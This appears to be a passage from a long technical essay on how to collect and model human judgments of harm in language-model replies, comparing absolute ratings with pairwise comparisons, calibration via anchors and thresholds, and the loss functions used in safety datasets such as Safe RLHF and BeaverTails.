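Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. Both groups considered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness together, so the results concern general quality more than harm. The researchers pooled three people's answers in each format and turned the ratings into an order:

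| | Comparison favours first reply | Comparison favours second reply | Comparison says equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply rated higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Second reply rated higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Both rated equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs and different results for 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show that this figure belongs to the language model GPT-3.5.)

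In most of that 59.4%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is 34% of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%), and rounding may be one reason. When the researchers measured agreement among raters, they averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, replies averaging 4.67 and 5.33 would have tied at 5. The researchers also told people making comparisons to use "equal" sparingly.

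Ratings and comparisons agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Given how often each format produced each result, unrelated answers would match in about 33% of pairs, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.11. But low agreement may come from noise or from differences between the two groups of people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three other people's comparisons 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Counted the same way, ratings and comparisons matched in about 63% of pairs.

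Changing the format therefore seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 63% pools three answers on each side, which should have made it higher if the formats measured the same thing. Format may have a real effect in these data, but it is much smaller than 59.4%.

The results for GPT-3.5 avoid one of these problems, since the same model answered in both formats. Its ratings and comparisons favored different replies in 38% of the pairs where neither format produced a tie. The researchers also repeated each comparison with the replies in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. However, the model rated most replies a 5 or a 6, so many of the differences between its ratings may have meant little.

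### What the two groups noticed

According to the abstract, people gave denser replies higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. The examples in the paper show the opposite. In one, the task was to describe the video game series *Age of Empires* from a passage. All three people who compared the replies chose the more detailed one and praised its detail. The raters gave that reply a 4 and the other a 5, and one rater complained that the detailed reply "simply copies the input". The people comparing may have noticed the difference in detail, while the raters could check each reply only against the instructions.

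A few examples can't establish a general rule in either direction. Across the human comparisons, the preferred and rejected replies both averaged 49.5 words and had almost the same number of different words.

Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both replies in a pair side by side. These ratings ordered the replies differently from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Since both used the same seven-point scale, this suggests that seeing a second reply can affect people's judgments even when they still answer with numbers. But the researchers didn't repeat the separate ratings, so some or all of the 58% could be ordinary inconsistency.

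The format people used to judge replies also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies that Alpaca wrote to a prompt. People judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated replies, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained one.

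With 553 test prompts, the 0.7-point lead for the rating-trained system could easily be chance. It is clearer that the comparison-trained system lost its large advantage when people switched to ratings. In a further test with a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, each system won in the format it was trained on, by 5.7 points for ratings and 3.4 for comparisons. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so these results may reflect its own biases. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with them could still overestimate the improvement.

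### Which answer to trust

One view is that people judge a case better when they can see others alongside it. Sunstein and colleagues believe that most people would, in principle, be more confident in judgments made this way. Comparing an insult with dangerous medical advice makes the rater consider how much each kind of harm matters, which they may not do when rating each one separately.

But one extra item gives people very little of the wider context, and whoever picks it can influence their answer. Sunstein and colleagues note that buffalo deaths may seem a small problem next to human deaths and a large one next to injuries to plants. They also accept the legal scholar Mark Kelman's point that people sometimes judge better when they stay within one category.

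The main argument for separate ratings is that users normally see one reply at a time. If a reply insults or frightens someone, the harm lies in its effect on that reader, who has no second reply for contrast. A rater who sees only that reply is in nearly the same position. This argument is much weaker for dangerous information. If a reply recommends three times the safe dose for a dog, following it will hurt the dog however friendly the reply seems. The best judge of that reply is someone who knows the right dose, whether they rate it by itself or compare it with another.

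A third possibility is that people have no settled view for either format to reveal. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that the dollar figures people give in surveys and jury trials express attitudes rather than fixed economic preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about harm ratings that change with the wording. The student with the two bets shows a different problem. Both the choice and the order of the prices stayed the same through three rounds, so people can answer each question consistently without having a single ranking behind their answers.

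Researchers could measure how common such conflicts are for harm by having the same people rate and compare the same replies twice in each format. Suppose a person's ratings put a pair in that person's true order 90% of the time, and comparisons do so 95% of the time. Two rounds of ratings would then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and two rounds of comparisons on 90.5%. A rating and a comparison should agree on 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). If they agreed on only 70%, noise around a single order would be a poor explanation for the conflicts. Having people also rate the replies side by side would show whether the conflicts came from seeing the second reply or from switching between numbers and choices.

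Finding that a person's ratings and comparisons disagree would not show which answer was right. For dangerous advice, researchers could ask vets or doctors which reply was more likely to cause an injury, then check whether ratings or comparisons came closer to the experts' judgment. For insults, they could show single replies to ordinary users and test which format better predicted how upset the users were. They could also show raters their own conflicting answers and ask them to reconsider. If most people settled on the same answer and kept to it a month later, that answer could reasonably be treated as their considered view.

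## Giving comparisons a zero point, and collecting both kinds of answer

Even if people's ratings and comparisons always gave the same order, comparisons alone couldn't tell a developer where to put a cut-off. In the Bradley-Terry model, the votes depend only on the gap between two scores, and adding a constant k to every score leaves the gap unchanged:

(s(D) + k) − (s(C) + k) = s(D) − s(C)

Thurstone's model also uses only the gap, so the same is true there. Suppose a developer wants scores above zero to mean "harmful". Scores of 1, 3, 3.4 and 6 would then mean that all four replies about the barking dog are harmful, while scores of −6, −4, −3.6 and −1 would mean that all four are harmless. Both sets predict the same votes, so more comparisons among the four replies can't show which set is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a separate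 calibration step if they want to block replies by their reward model score.

Comparing only replies to the same prompt makes the problem worse. Suppose another user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and people compare those replies only with one another. A developer could add one constant to all the dog scores and a different constant to all the wasp scores without changing any predicted comparison. The worst wasp reply might be more harmful than D or less harmful than A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of a comparison-trained reward model arbitrary for each prompt. Such a model scores both sets of replies, but no comparison has tested how harmful one set is relative to the other. Comparing a few wasp replies with a few dog replies would put both sets on the same scale, though a developer could still add one constant to every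 score without changing any prediction.

### When most items are harmless

Random pairing also wastes a lot of effort when harm is rare. If 12% of items are harmful, a random pair has a 77% chance (0.88²) of containing no harmful item, and a random set of four has a 60% chance (0.88⁴).

| Share of items that are harmful | Pairs with no harmful item | Pairs with two | Sets of four with no harmful item | Sets of four with two or more |
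|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 77% | 1.4% | 60% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.01% | 96% | 0.06% |

If 1% of items are harmful, 10,000 random comparisons would include about one between two harmful items and about 9,800 between two harmless ones. Jigsaw noted that people often choose at random when both items are harmless. In best-worst scaling, 96% of the "most harmful" picks would come from sets that contain nothing harmful.

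If 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, people would find most of them by giving each item one yes/no label. They could then compare the items they found with one another, in up to 4,950 pairs.

### When new items arrive

Each comparison job has its own zero point, so if a team scores 500 replies in March and another 500 in June, a score of 1 may stand for different amounts of harm in the two months. The team can refit one model to all the answers if some comparisons pair a March reply with a June reply, much as Glenn and colleagues advised for best-worst scores. But refitting also changes the old scores, so the team has to set its cut-off again.

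Alternatively, the team can include some March replies in the June job and use them to link the two scales:

| Shared reply | March score | June score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Third | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The average difference is 1.2, so subtracting 1.2 from every June score puts them all on the March scale. If the June scores had been 0.2, 3.2 and 6.2, the gaps between the shared replies would have doubled. This can happen when the June judges are more careful, because more lopsided votes produce larger gaps. The team would then need to halve the June scores before shifting them, and it would need at least two shared replies to notice the change in the gaps.

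Health researchers give each health problem a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death, so that they can add up the effects of different diseases. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) had people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden read about two people with health problems and choose the healthier one. The scores from any two of the countries correlated at between 0.86 and 0.94, but their zero and unit were arbitrary. Most of the 255 health states already had weights from an earlier global study, so the researchers fitted a curve from their new scores to the old weights and used it to calculate weights for 43 new states. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* describes the same step. This method keeps the new weights on the same scale as the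 old ones, but it also carries over any errors in the old weights.

Ratings also need linking when the raters change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* used 17 annotators in its first phase and 12 in its second, and both panels used the same written descriptions of the five levels of harm. If the second panel applied them more strictly, newer models would look more harmful than they were. Having the second panel rate a sample of first-phase replies would show how much of any change in ratings came from the change of panel.

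### Anchor items

Linking keeps a scale fixed, but someone still has to decide where harm begins. A policy team can agree on several replies that are barely acceptable and several that are barely harmful. Raters compare new replies with these anchor items in every batch, and analysts set zero midway between the scores of the two groups of anchors. If 14 of 20 people judge a new reply worse than an anchor item at zero, its score is ln(14/6) = 0.85. The standard error is about 0.49, so 20 comparisons aren't quite enough to be confident that the reply is above the cut-off.

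A poor choice of anchor can put most items on the wrong side of a cut-off without changing their order much. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, included "full health" and "being dead" among 258 health states that 5,916 people compared. They converted the scores into disability weights in two ways. One used only the comparisons and fixed the two anchors at 0 and 1. The other added a question in which people chose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing a larger number of non-fatal illnesses.

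| | Earlier global study | Comparisons with anchors | Comparisons plus the extra question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild episode of infectious disease | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.281 | 0.614 | 0.348 |
| Terminal illness without medication | 0.519 | 0.737 | 0.370 |
| Share of health states below 0.4 | 85.5% | 30% | 98.6% |

Both new sets of weights correlated at about 0.80 with the earlier ones, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have no reason to prefer either. But with a cut-off at 0.4, severe diarrhoea would count as serious under one set, while even terminal illness would not under the other. Ock and colleagues chose the version with anchors alone, partly because it was simpler and spread the health states out more evenly, though an even spread is weak evidence that the weights are right.

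Full health and death are also far from most illnesses, so comparisons with them produce nearly unanimous votes, which don't measure well how far apart two items are. A weather forecast and a bomb recipe would probably make poor anchors for harm for the same reason. Anchors near the cut-off give more information where the developer needs it.

A separate question meant to set the scale can also fail. Haagsma and colleagues asked people to choose between preventing deaths and preventing illnesses. Raising the number of illnesses prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose to prevent the illnesses by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. The answers were too noisy to set the scale, so the researchers used the old weights instead.

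Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) used an easier question to set the scale in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*. They collected comparisons from 1,450 people in the UK and had the same people rate just three states, one of which was death. A project measuring harm could likewise collect mostly comparisons and a few ratings from each person, but an error in those ratings would shift every score.

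### Letting people answer "neither"

A comparison form can also offer "neither is harmful" as an answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, worked out the statistics for a similar choice, in which people either pick the best reply or reject all of them as not good enough. Applied to harm, "neither" gets a fixed score of 0, and the chances for replies B and C are:

P(C is more harmful) = e^s(C) / (1 + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

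P(neither is harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

Dividing the first line by the second gives e^s(C), so a reply's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its votes to the votes for "neither". Suppose 20 people choose B, 30 choose C and 50 choose "neither". B scores ln(20/50) = −0.92 and C scores ln(30/50) = −0.51, so both are on the acceptable side of zero. A plain comparison would have shown only that C is 0.41 above B.

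The formula assumes that people's impressions of the two replies vary independently, which Rho and Lee acknowledge is an approximation. This assumption can shift the zero point when the replies are alike. Suppose half of all raters consider a reply harmful. Shown alone, it would get as many votes as "neither" and score 0. If raters see two nearly identical copies, half still answer "neither" and the others split evenly between the copies. Each copy then scores ln(25/50) = −0.69 and looks acceptable, even though the raters' opinions of the reply haven't changed.

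Developers can also move the zero by discarding answers. When harm is rare, most answers will be "neither", and a developer might keep only one in eight of the "neither" answers to give the model a balanced mix. This multiplies every reply's odds against "neither" by eight and adds ln 8, or 2.08, to its score. B and C would rise to 1.16 and 1.57, and both would count as harmful. Rho and Lee advise against all such rebalancing. A developer who knows what fraction was kept could instead subtract the 2.08 afterwards.

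In Rho and Lee's model, the standard for an acceptable reply varies with the prompt. That makes sense for quality, since people demand more accuracy from a factual answer than from a story. For harm, it could hide a calibration problem, because people reading replies to a vicious request might become more tolerant, and zero would then mean more harm for that prompt than for others.

Rho and Lee tested their method on computer-generated film reviews, with a sentiment model and random noise standing in for people's choices. They found that a learned zero is risky when software picks the best of many candidates, because the software tends to pick ones that the model has overrated. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of bad reviews that the model accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. A stricter threshold, applied after each batch of 16, cut the number to 63. The test couldn't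 show how real people would use the extra answer.

Some developers have collected similar answers for other purposes. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could answer "Neither response is valid", but its makers removed those answers before training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how raters of the Sparrow chatbot marked comparisons in which every reply was poor. Training then pushed those replies' preference scores below zero. A separate model estimated whether a reply broke a rule, so the developers didn't have to infer that from the preference score.

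Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on harm in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, though with a language model as the judge. A post gets a point each time the judge calls it the more harmful of a pair, and neither post gets a point if both are harmless. Suppose a batch of 20 posts has two harmful ones, and a judge who makes no errors compares each pair once. If the judge always had to choose, the rudest harmless post could get 17 points, one fewer than the milder harmful post. If the judge can also answer that both posts are harmless, all the harmless posts get 0, and the harmful ones still get 18 and 19.

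If all 20 posts in a batch are harmful, the mildest one still gets 0 because it loses every comparison. Oak and colleagues didn't face this problem because at most half of the posts in each batch were harmful. Adding one post known to be harmless would solve it, because the mildest harmful post would then get a point.

### Labelling first, then ranking what is harmful

People can also label each reply as harmful or harmless and then rank only the harmful ones. Atil and colleagues combined the two steps, with 0 for harmless replies. Because their ranks start again in each set, a 1 doesn't always mean the same thing. Analysts can avoid this problem by splitting each set into labels and comparisons before they calculate anything:

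| Numbers for replies X, Y and Z | Harmful replies | Comparisons between harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | X, Y, Z | Z worse than Y, Y worse than X, Z worse than X |
| 0, 1, 2 | Y, Z | Z worse than Y |
| 0, 0, 1 | Z | none |
| 0, 0, 0 | none | none |

In the third row, Z could be anything from a rude remark to a plan for murder, because the set contains no other harmful reply to compare it with. A model could still estimate Z's score if Z appeared in other sets or if raters compared it with anchor items.

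The wording of the task may have added to the confusion. The paper describes the numbers both as a ranking from 1 to 3 and as a scale on which 3 means "very harmful". Students who saw one appalling reply and two harmless ones could reasonably have marked the appalling one 1 or 3.

Atil and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings even if some items are unranked and equals 1 when the rankings match perfectly. On 85 prompts, the students' answers had an overlap of 0.66 with those of two experts. This is the only hybrid format described here that has been tried on harmful model outputs. The students didn't also judge the same replies in a plain format, so we don't know whether the hybrid format works better.

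### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

A project that collects ratings and comparisons needs a way to turn them into one set of scores. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, proposed a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison between an item and an unseen threshold, t. The model estimates t along with the scores. For yes/no ratings, t takes the place of the second item's score in the Bradley-Terry formula:

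P(C called harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(C) − t))

If 73% of people call C harmful, C scores 1 above the threshold, t. If 73% also judge D worse than C, D scores 2 above t, and about 88% of people should call D harmful, even if nobody has rated it. Adding the same constant to every score and to t still changes no prediction, but it also leaves each item's distance from the threshold unchanged, and a filter needs only that distance.

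SCoRa uses one threshold for all raters, although a strict rater's threshold for harm is lower than a lenient rater's. Analysts could give each rater a separate threshold, much like the rater term Kennedy and colleagues used for hate speech. The formula for comparisons would stay the same.

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on simulated answers about 100 items. Mixing the formats did not improve accuracy when ratings and comparisons cost the same and all items mattered equally. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix were almost equally accurate, with comparisons slightly ahead.

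Mixing ratings and comparisons was more accurate than using either alone in a different setting, where a comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items had extreme scores, and the accuracy measure gave far more weight to the highest scores. The simulated raters first rated single items, and the software then mostly chose comparisons between items with high estimated scores. In the clearest case, each format alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, while mixes with 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons reached about 0.9.

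That case had a budget of 100,000 ratings for 100 items. Even with half the budget spent on comparisons, each item got about 500 ratings, far more than any labelling project could afford. The gains were smaller with smaller budgets. The accuracy measure gives an item about 148 times as much weight as one five points lower, so a few items may determine the result. This measure suits a moderation team looking for the worst posts better than a developer sorting borderline replies.

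### Order from comparisons, scale from ratings

Zhao and colleagues combined comparisons and ratings in a study of Chinese paintings, using real experts who judged beauty and technique rather than harm. For each type of painting and aspect of quality, the researchers chose three to six anchor paintings with ratings near 2, 3 or 4, picking those on which the experts disagreed least. They then scored all the paintings with Elo, a system from chess that adjusts both competitors' scores after each contest. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors' scores 15% of the way back towards values that matched their ratings. Finally, they used a curve fitted to the anchors to convert the scores to the five-point scale.

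A second statistical method with the same anchors gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.994. Without anchors, the average difference between the two methods grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points. Anchors therefore bring the two methods' scores closer together, but they would do so even if the anchor ratings were wrong, since both methods pull scores towards the same values.

Individual experts also agreed with the group more closely when comparing paintings than when rating them. Spearman's rank correlation between an individual expert and the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Each expert helped form the consensus, which raises both sets of figures. However, the comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about seven.

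One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the whole panel's ratings. The two correlations aren't directly comparable because they use different reference rankings, but the ratings clearly gave a lot of information for the time they took.

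Choosing anchors would be harder for harm. A developer would want anchors in the middle of the harm scale that raters agree on, but raters disagree most about items there.

### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use software to find the best k items in a pool, which for harm would be the k worst. After every answer, the software chooses whether to request another rating or a comparison. It estimates each item's score and the uncertainty in that score, and sets a moving cutoff that k items are expected to exceed. It then chooses the question that should most reduce serious mistakes around the cutoff per unit of money or time. Near the end of the budget, it switches to questions that could immediately change the selection.

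In the simulations, the software had a budget of four units per item, for pools of 10 to 160 items. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating used one unit and was right 75% of the time. A comparison used two or three units and was right 85% of the time. The software used the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, then switched to comparisons between items near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured the loss, meaning how much worse the selected items were than the true best k. The loss was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large with ratings alone as with both methods.

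Comparisons alone did about as well as a mix of comparisons and ratings when each comparison used two units of the budget. When each used three, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mix. Much of the benefit doesn't require clever software. Spending half of the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons did worse than the fully flexible method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, but the difference was sometimes small.

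The software needs good estimates of how accurate its raters are. When simulated raters were much more accurate than estimated, the loss was 41% higher for 80 items and 74% higher for 160 items than with correct estimates, because the software underused the cheap ratings.

The method is designed to find the k best items, not to apply a fixed cut-off. Goldberger and Rudi deliberately give no credit for learning the average level of the items, because moving all the scores up together doesn't change which k are the best. But a harm filter needs that average level, which determines whether 5 or 500 outputs are above the cut-off. A moderation team that can review 100 posts a day could use the method as it is, but a developer who has to block every harmful reply would need to change what the software is set up to learn.

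### Fifty hours for 1,000 outputs

Nobody appears to have tested SCoRa, the painting method or adaptive mixing on harm, so the budget below uses invented but plausible numbers. A team has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful, and 50 hours of raters' time. A rating on the 0-to-100 slider takes 30 seconds and a comparison takes 50 seconds. The cut-off on the slider is 50.

One person's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 15, so single ratings from different people have a standard deviation of about 18 points. To be cautious, suppose a comparison is as noisy as the difference between two ratings by one person, which has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

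If the team spent all 50 hours on random pairs, it would get 3,600 comparisons but still have no cut-off. About 3,249 of the comparisons would be between two harmless outputs, 342 between a harmful and a harmless one, and only nine between two harmful ones.

If the team instead rates every output twice, the ratings take 16.7 hours. Suppose 200 outputs then have average ratings between 25 and 75. The team treats the other 800 as settled and uses the remaining 33.3 hours on these 200. That is enough time to compare each one 12 times with anchor items at the cut-off, or to collect 20 more ratings of each.

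The table gives the chance of wrongly passing an output whose true harm is 60. Its last column assumes that raters give scores five points lower in the second round, which could happen because they now see a much nastier batch:

| Plan | Ratings stay steady | Second-round ratings drop by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every output with anchor items, 3.6 times on average | 16% | no second round |
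| Rate every output six times | 9% | no second round |
| Rate twice, then compare borderline outputs 12 times | 3% | 3% |
| Rate twice, then rate borderline outputs 20 more times | 1% | 8% |

Most of the improvement comes from concentrating on borderline outputs, whichever format the team uses. If ratings stay steady, collecting more of them is the better choice, but a drop of about three points removes that advantage. The 20 extra ratings also have to come from 20 different people, or differences in raters' strictness won't average out.

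The comparisons might do better than the table suggests, because raters would soon memorize the anchor items and compare faster. If a comparison took 35 seconds, the team could collect 17 per output, and the chance of a miss would fall to between 1% and 2%. But the plan depends on the anchors lying at 50. If they really lie at 55, the chance of a miss rises to about 12%, and collecting more comparisons won't correct the error.

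The team could also protect the ratings by mixing ten anchor items into the second round. Twenty ratings of each would take less than two hours and show how far scores had dropped since the first round. The team could then add that amount back to every second-round rating, as long as the anchor items had dropped by about as much as the outputs around them.

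## What each format does to the model trained on it

Training adjusts a model's scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit people's answers. Write r(C) for the harm score that the model gives reply C. For an absolute rating y, the usual loss is the squared error:

(r(C) − y)²

For a comparison in which someone judged D worse than C, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. It is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gives to that answer:

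−log σ(r(D) − r(C))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic curve, so σ(0) is 50% and σ(2) is 88%.

### What each loss teaches about C and D

Suppose a model starts by scoring C at 2 and D at 2.5, and each training step moves a score by a tenth of the slope of the loss. A judge who rates the replies 3 and 5 also says that D is worse:

| | C | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
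| After one step on the ratings | 2.20 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| After one step on the comparison | 1.96 | 2.54 | 0.58 |
| End of training on the ratings | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| End of training on comparisons, if 75% of people judge D worse | 1.70 | 2.80 | 1.10 |

Training on the rating raises C's score because 2 is too low. Training on the comparison lowers it because the loss depends only on the gap between C's and D's scores, and lowering C's score widens that gap. Scores of 101.70 and 102.80 would fit the comparisons equally well. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same weights, so a training step on C and D also changes the scores of similar replies, which is how the model can score replies that nobody has judged.

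The two losses also respond differently to unusual answers. Squared error pushes hardest on the largest errors, so one careless rating of 100 can change a score a lot. The push from a comparison never exceeds 1 and weakens as the gap grows, from 0.38 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. It never reaches zero, so if everyone judges D worse, the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average rating, so it also learns the raters' habits. Rater 1 gave C a 30 and Rater 2 gave it a 70. If both rate it, the model learns 50, but if strict raters like Rater 2 label most of the medical replies, the model learns to rate medical replies as more harmful. It can't learn this from the two raters' comparisons, because both put the replies in the same order.

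### Ties, and pairs with no good reply

Developers often drop pairs that people marked "equal", since the comparison loss requires a winner. Counting a tie as half a win for each reply instead trains the model to give the two replies closer scores. When the scores are 1 point apart, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap is 0.23.

Suppose 100 people compare a curt refusal with a friendly one. Ninety-five call them equally harmful, and the other five call the curt one worse. If each tie counts as half a win for each reply, the model learns a gap of only 0.10. If the developer drops the ties, all the remaining votes go one way, so the model learns that curtness is harmful and widens the gap without limit. Ratings avoid this problem because the model learns to score both replies 1 if people rate both 1.

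Pairs of harmful replies cause a different problem. If people compare D with a reply that explains how to kill the dog, they pick D as less harmful. The loss then pushes D's harm score down as hard as it would push down a harmless reply's score, given the same score gap between winner and loser. Many training methods judge each new reply against the chatbot's other replies to the same prompt. If those are all about as bad as D or worse, the chatbot learns to write more replies like D. The comparison is correct, and moving towards D is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show that both replies are unacceptable. If the data never pair such replies with a good one, the model also has to extrapolate to score a refusal.

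### How safety datasets have asked the question

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, using their own idea of harm, so the conversations tended to become more harmful over time. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they concede that the data are probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

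Anthropic used absolute ratings to measure how well such attacks worked. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), attackers rated on a five-point scale how far they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Reviewers later rated the same attacks on the same scale and agreed poorly with one another. The scale measures an attack's success, which isn't quite the same as harm, since an attacker who tries for a mild insult and gets one has succeeded completely.

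Researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight harmfulness evaluators to the same model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cut-off could change the measured success rate. In one comparison, the choice also changed which model looked more robust. The test covered only two models and two kinds of attack.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human judgments of harm with feedback from an AI model, but keeps human comparisons for helpfulness. This removes differences between human raters in judging harm, but the developer still has to decide whether to ask the AI model for comparisons or ratings.

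*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Peking University, combines yes/no labels with rankings, collected in the same two steps as Safe RLHF. When annotators ranked replies for harmlessness, they could see the safety labels and had to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one.

The annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels but only 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. About 45% of the labels were "safe", so chance alone would produce 51% agreement on them, and the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.63. For the comparisons, the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.22 if there were no ties, and about 0.41 if ties, wins and losses were equally common.

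This reverses the result of the sentiment experiment, where comparative answers were more reliable. The choice of pairs probably explains the difference. Both replies in a pair usually answered the same provocative question and came from the same small model, so in many pairs they must have been nearly equal in harm, while the yes/no question covered everything from polite refusals to instructions for crimes. The figures show that comparisons of similar replies give a model very noisy training data, but they don't show that people are worse at comparing than at labelling.

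### Severity levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same university, added three levels of severity. It defines minor harm as harm that breaks no law and that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and needs a response from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources.

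These definitions are more specific than "very harmful", but each level is broad. The guidelines list abuse of a single unprotected animal as minor, so reply D would apparently be minor, as would a reply that explained how to kill the dog. A fraudulent investment scheme and a killing could both be moderate. Annotators therefore also compared replies and had to pick the safer one even when both had the same level, unless the two were nearly identical. These comparisons rank replies within a level, which the labels can't do.

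Reported agreement ranged from 82.3%, between crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. The figures aren't separated by format, so they can't show whether levels or comparisons were more reliable. They may also be too high, because the annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasons before deciding, and people who have read the same advice probably agree more often than people who judge alone.

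The team trained a safety classifier on the severity levels. It separated safe from unsafe replies with 93% accuracy but was least reliable near the boundary between them. Its F1 was 0.49 for minor harm, the level closest to safe, compared with 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe harm.

### One comparison and two signs

The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from both formats at once. For a pair in which people judged reply w more harmful than reply l, Dai and colleagues add three terms:

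loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

C is the cost, or harm score, and s is +1 for a reply people labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two terms are small when harmful replies have costs above zero and harmless replies have costs below it.

Suppose people label the noise gadget, B, harmless and the remark about allergy tablets, C, harmful, and also judge C worse. Here is the loss for two sets of costs with the same gap:

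| Term | B at 1, C at 3 | B at −1, C at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: C is worse than B | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sign: C is harmful | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Sign: B is harmless | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.49 | 0.75 |

The comparison term is the same in both columns. The total falls by half because the second set puts zero between the two replies. Dai and colleagues point out that each label works like a comparison with an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. (SCoRa's threshold for ratings uses the same idea.)

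On test data from all three rounds of training, the cost model gave the right safety label 85.83% of the time but matched people's harmlessness comparisons 70.44% of the time. The second figure is better than it looks, because crowdworkers in the first round agreed with one another on only 66.53% of safety comparisons. At that rate of agreement, if every pair were equally hard, even a model that always picked the right order would match only about 79% of individual crowdworkers' answers.

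Dai and colleagues used the cost model to train Alpaca-7B. After three rounds, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of its replies to the team's own test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%. This was a large improvement for 2023, but the starting model was weak by today's standards and had few safeguards.

Training limited the average cost, so the distances between scores mattered as well as their signs. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which counts as safe even though one reply is very harmful. The comparisons help determine those distances, but people's answers may measure them poorly at the extremes.

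### What came after Safe RLHF

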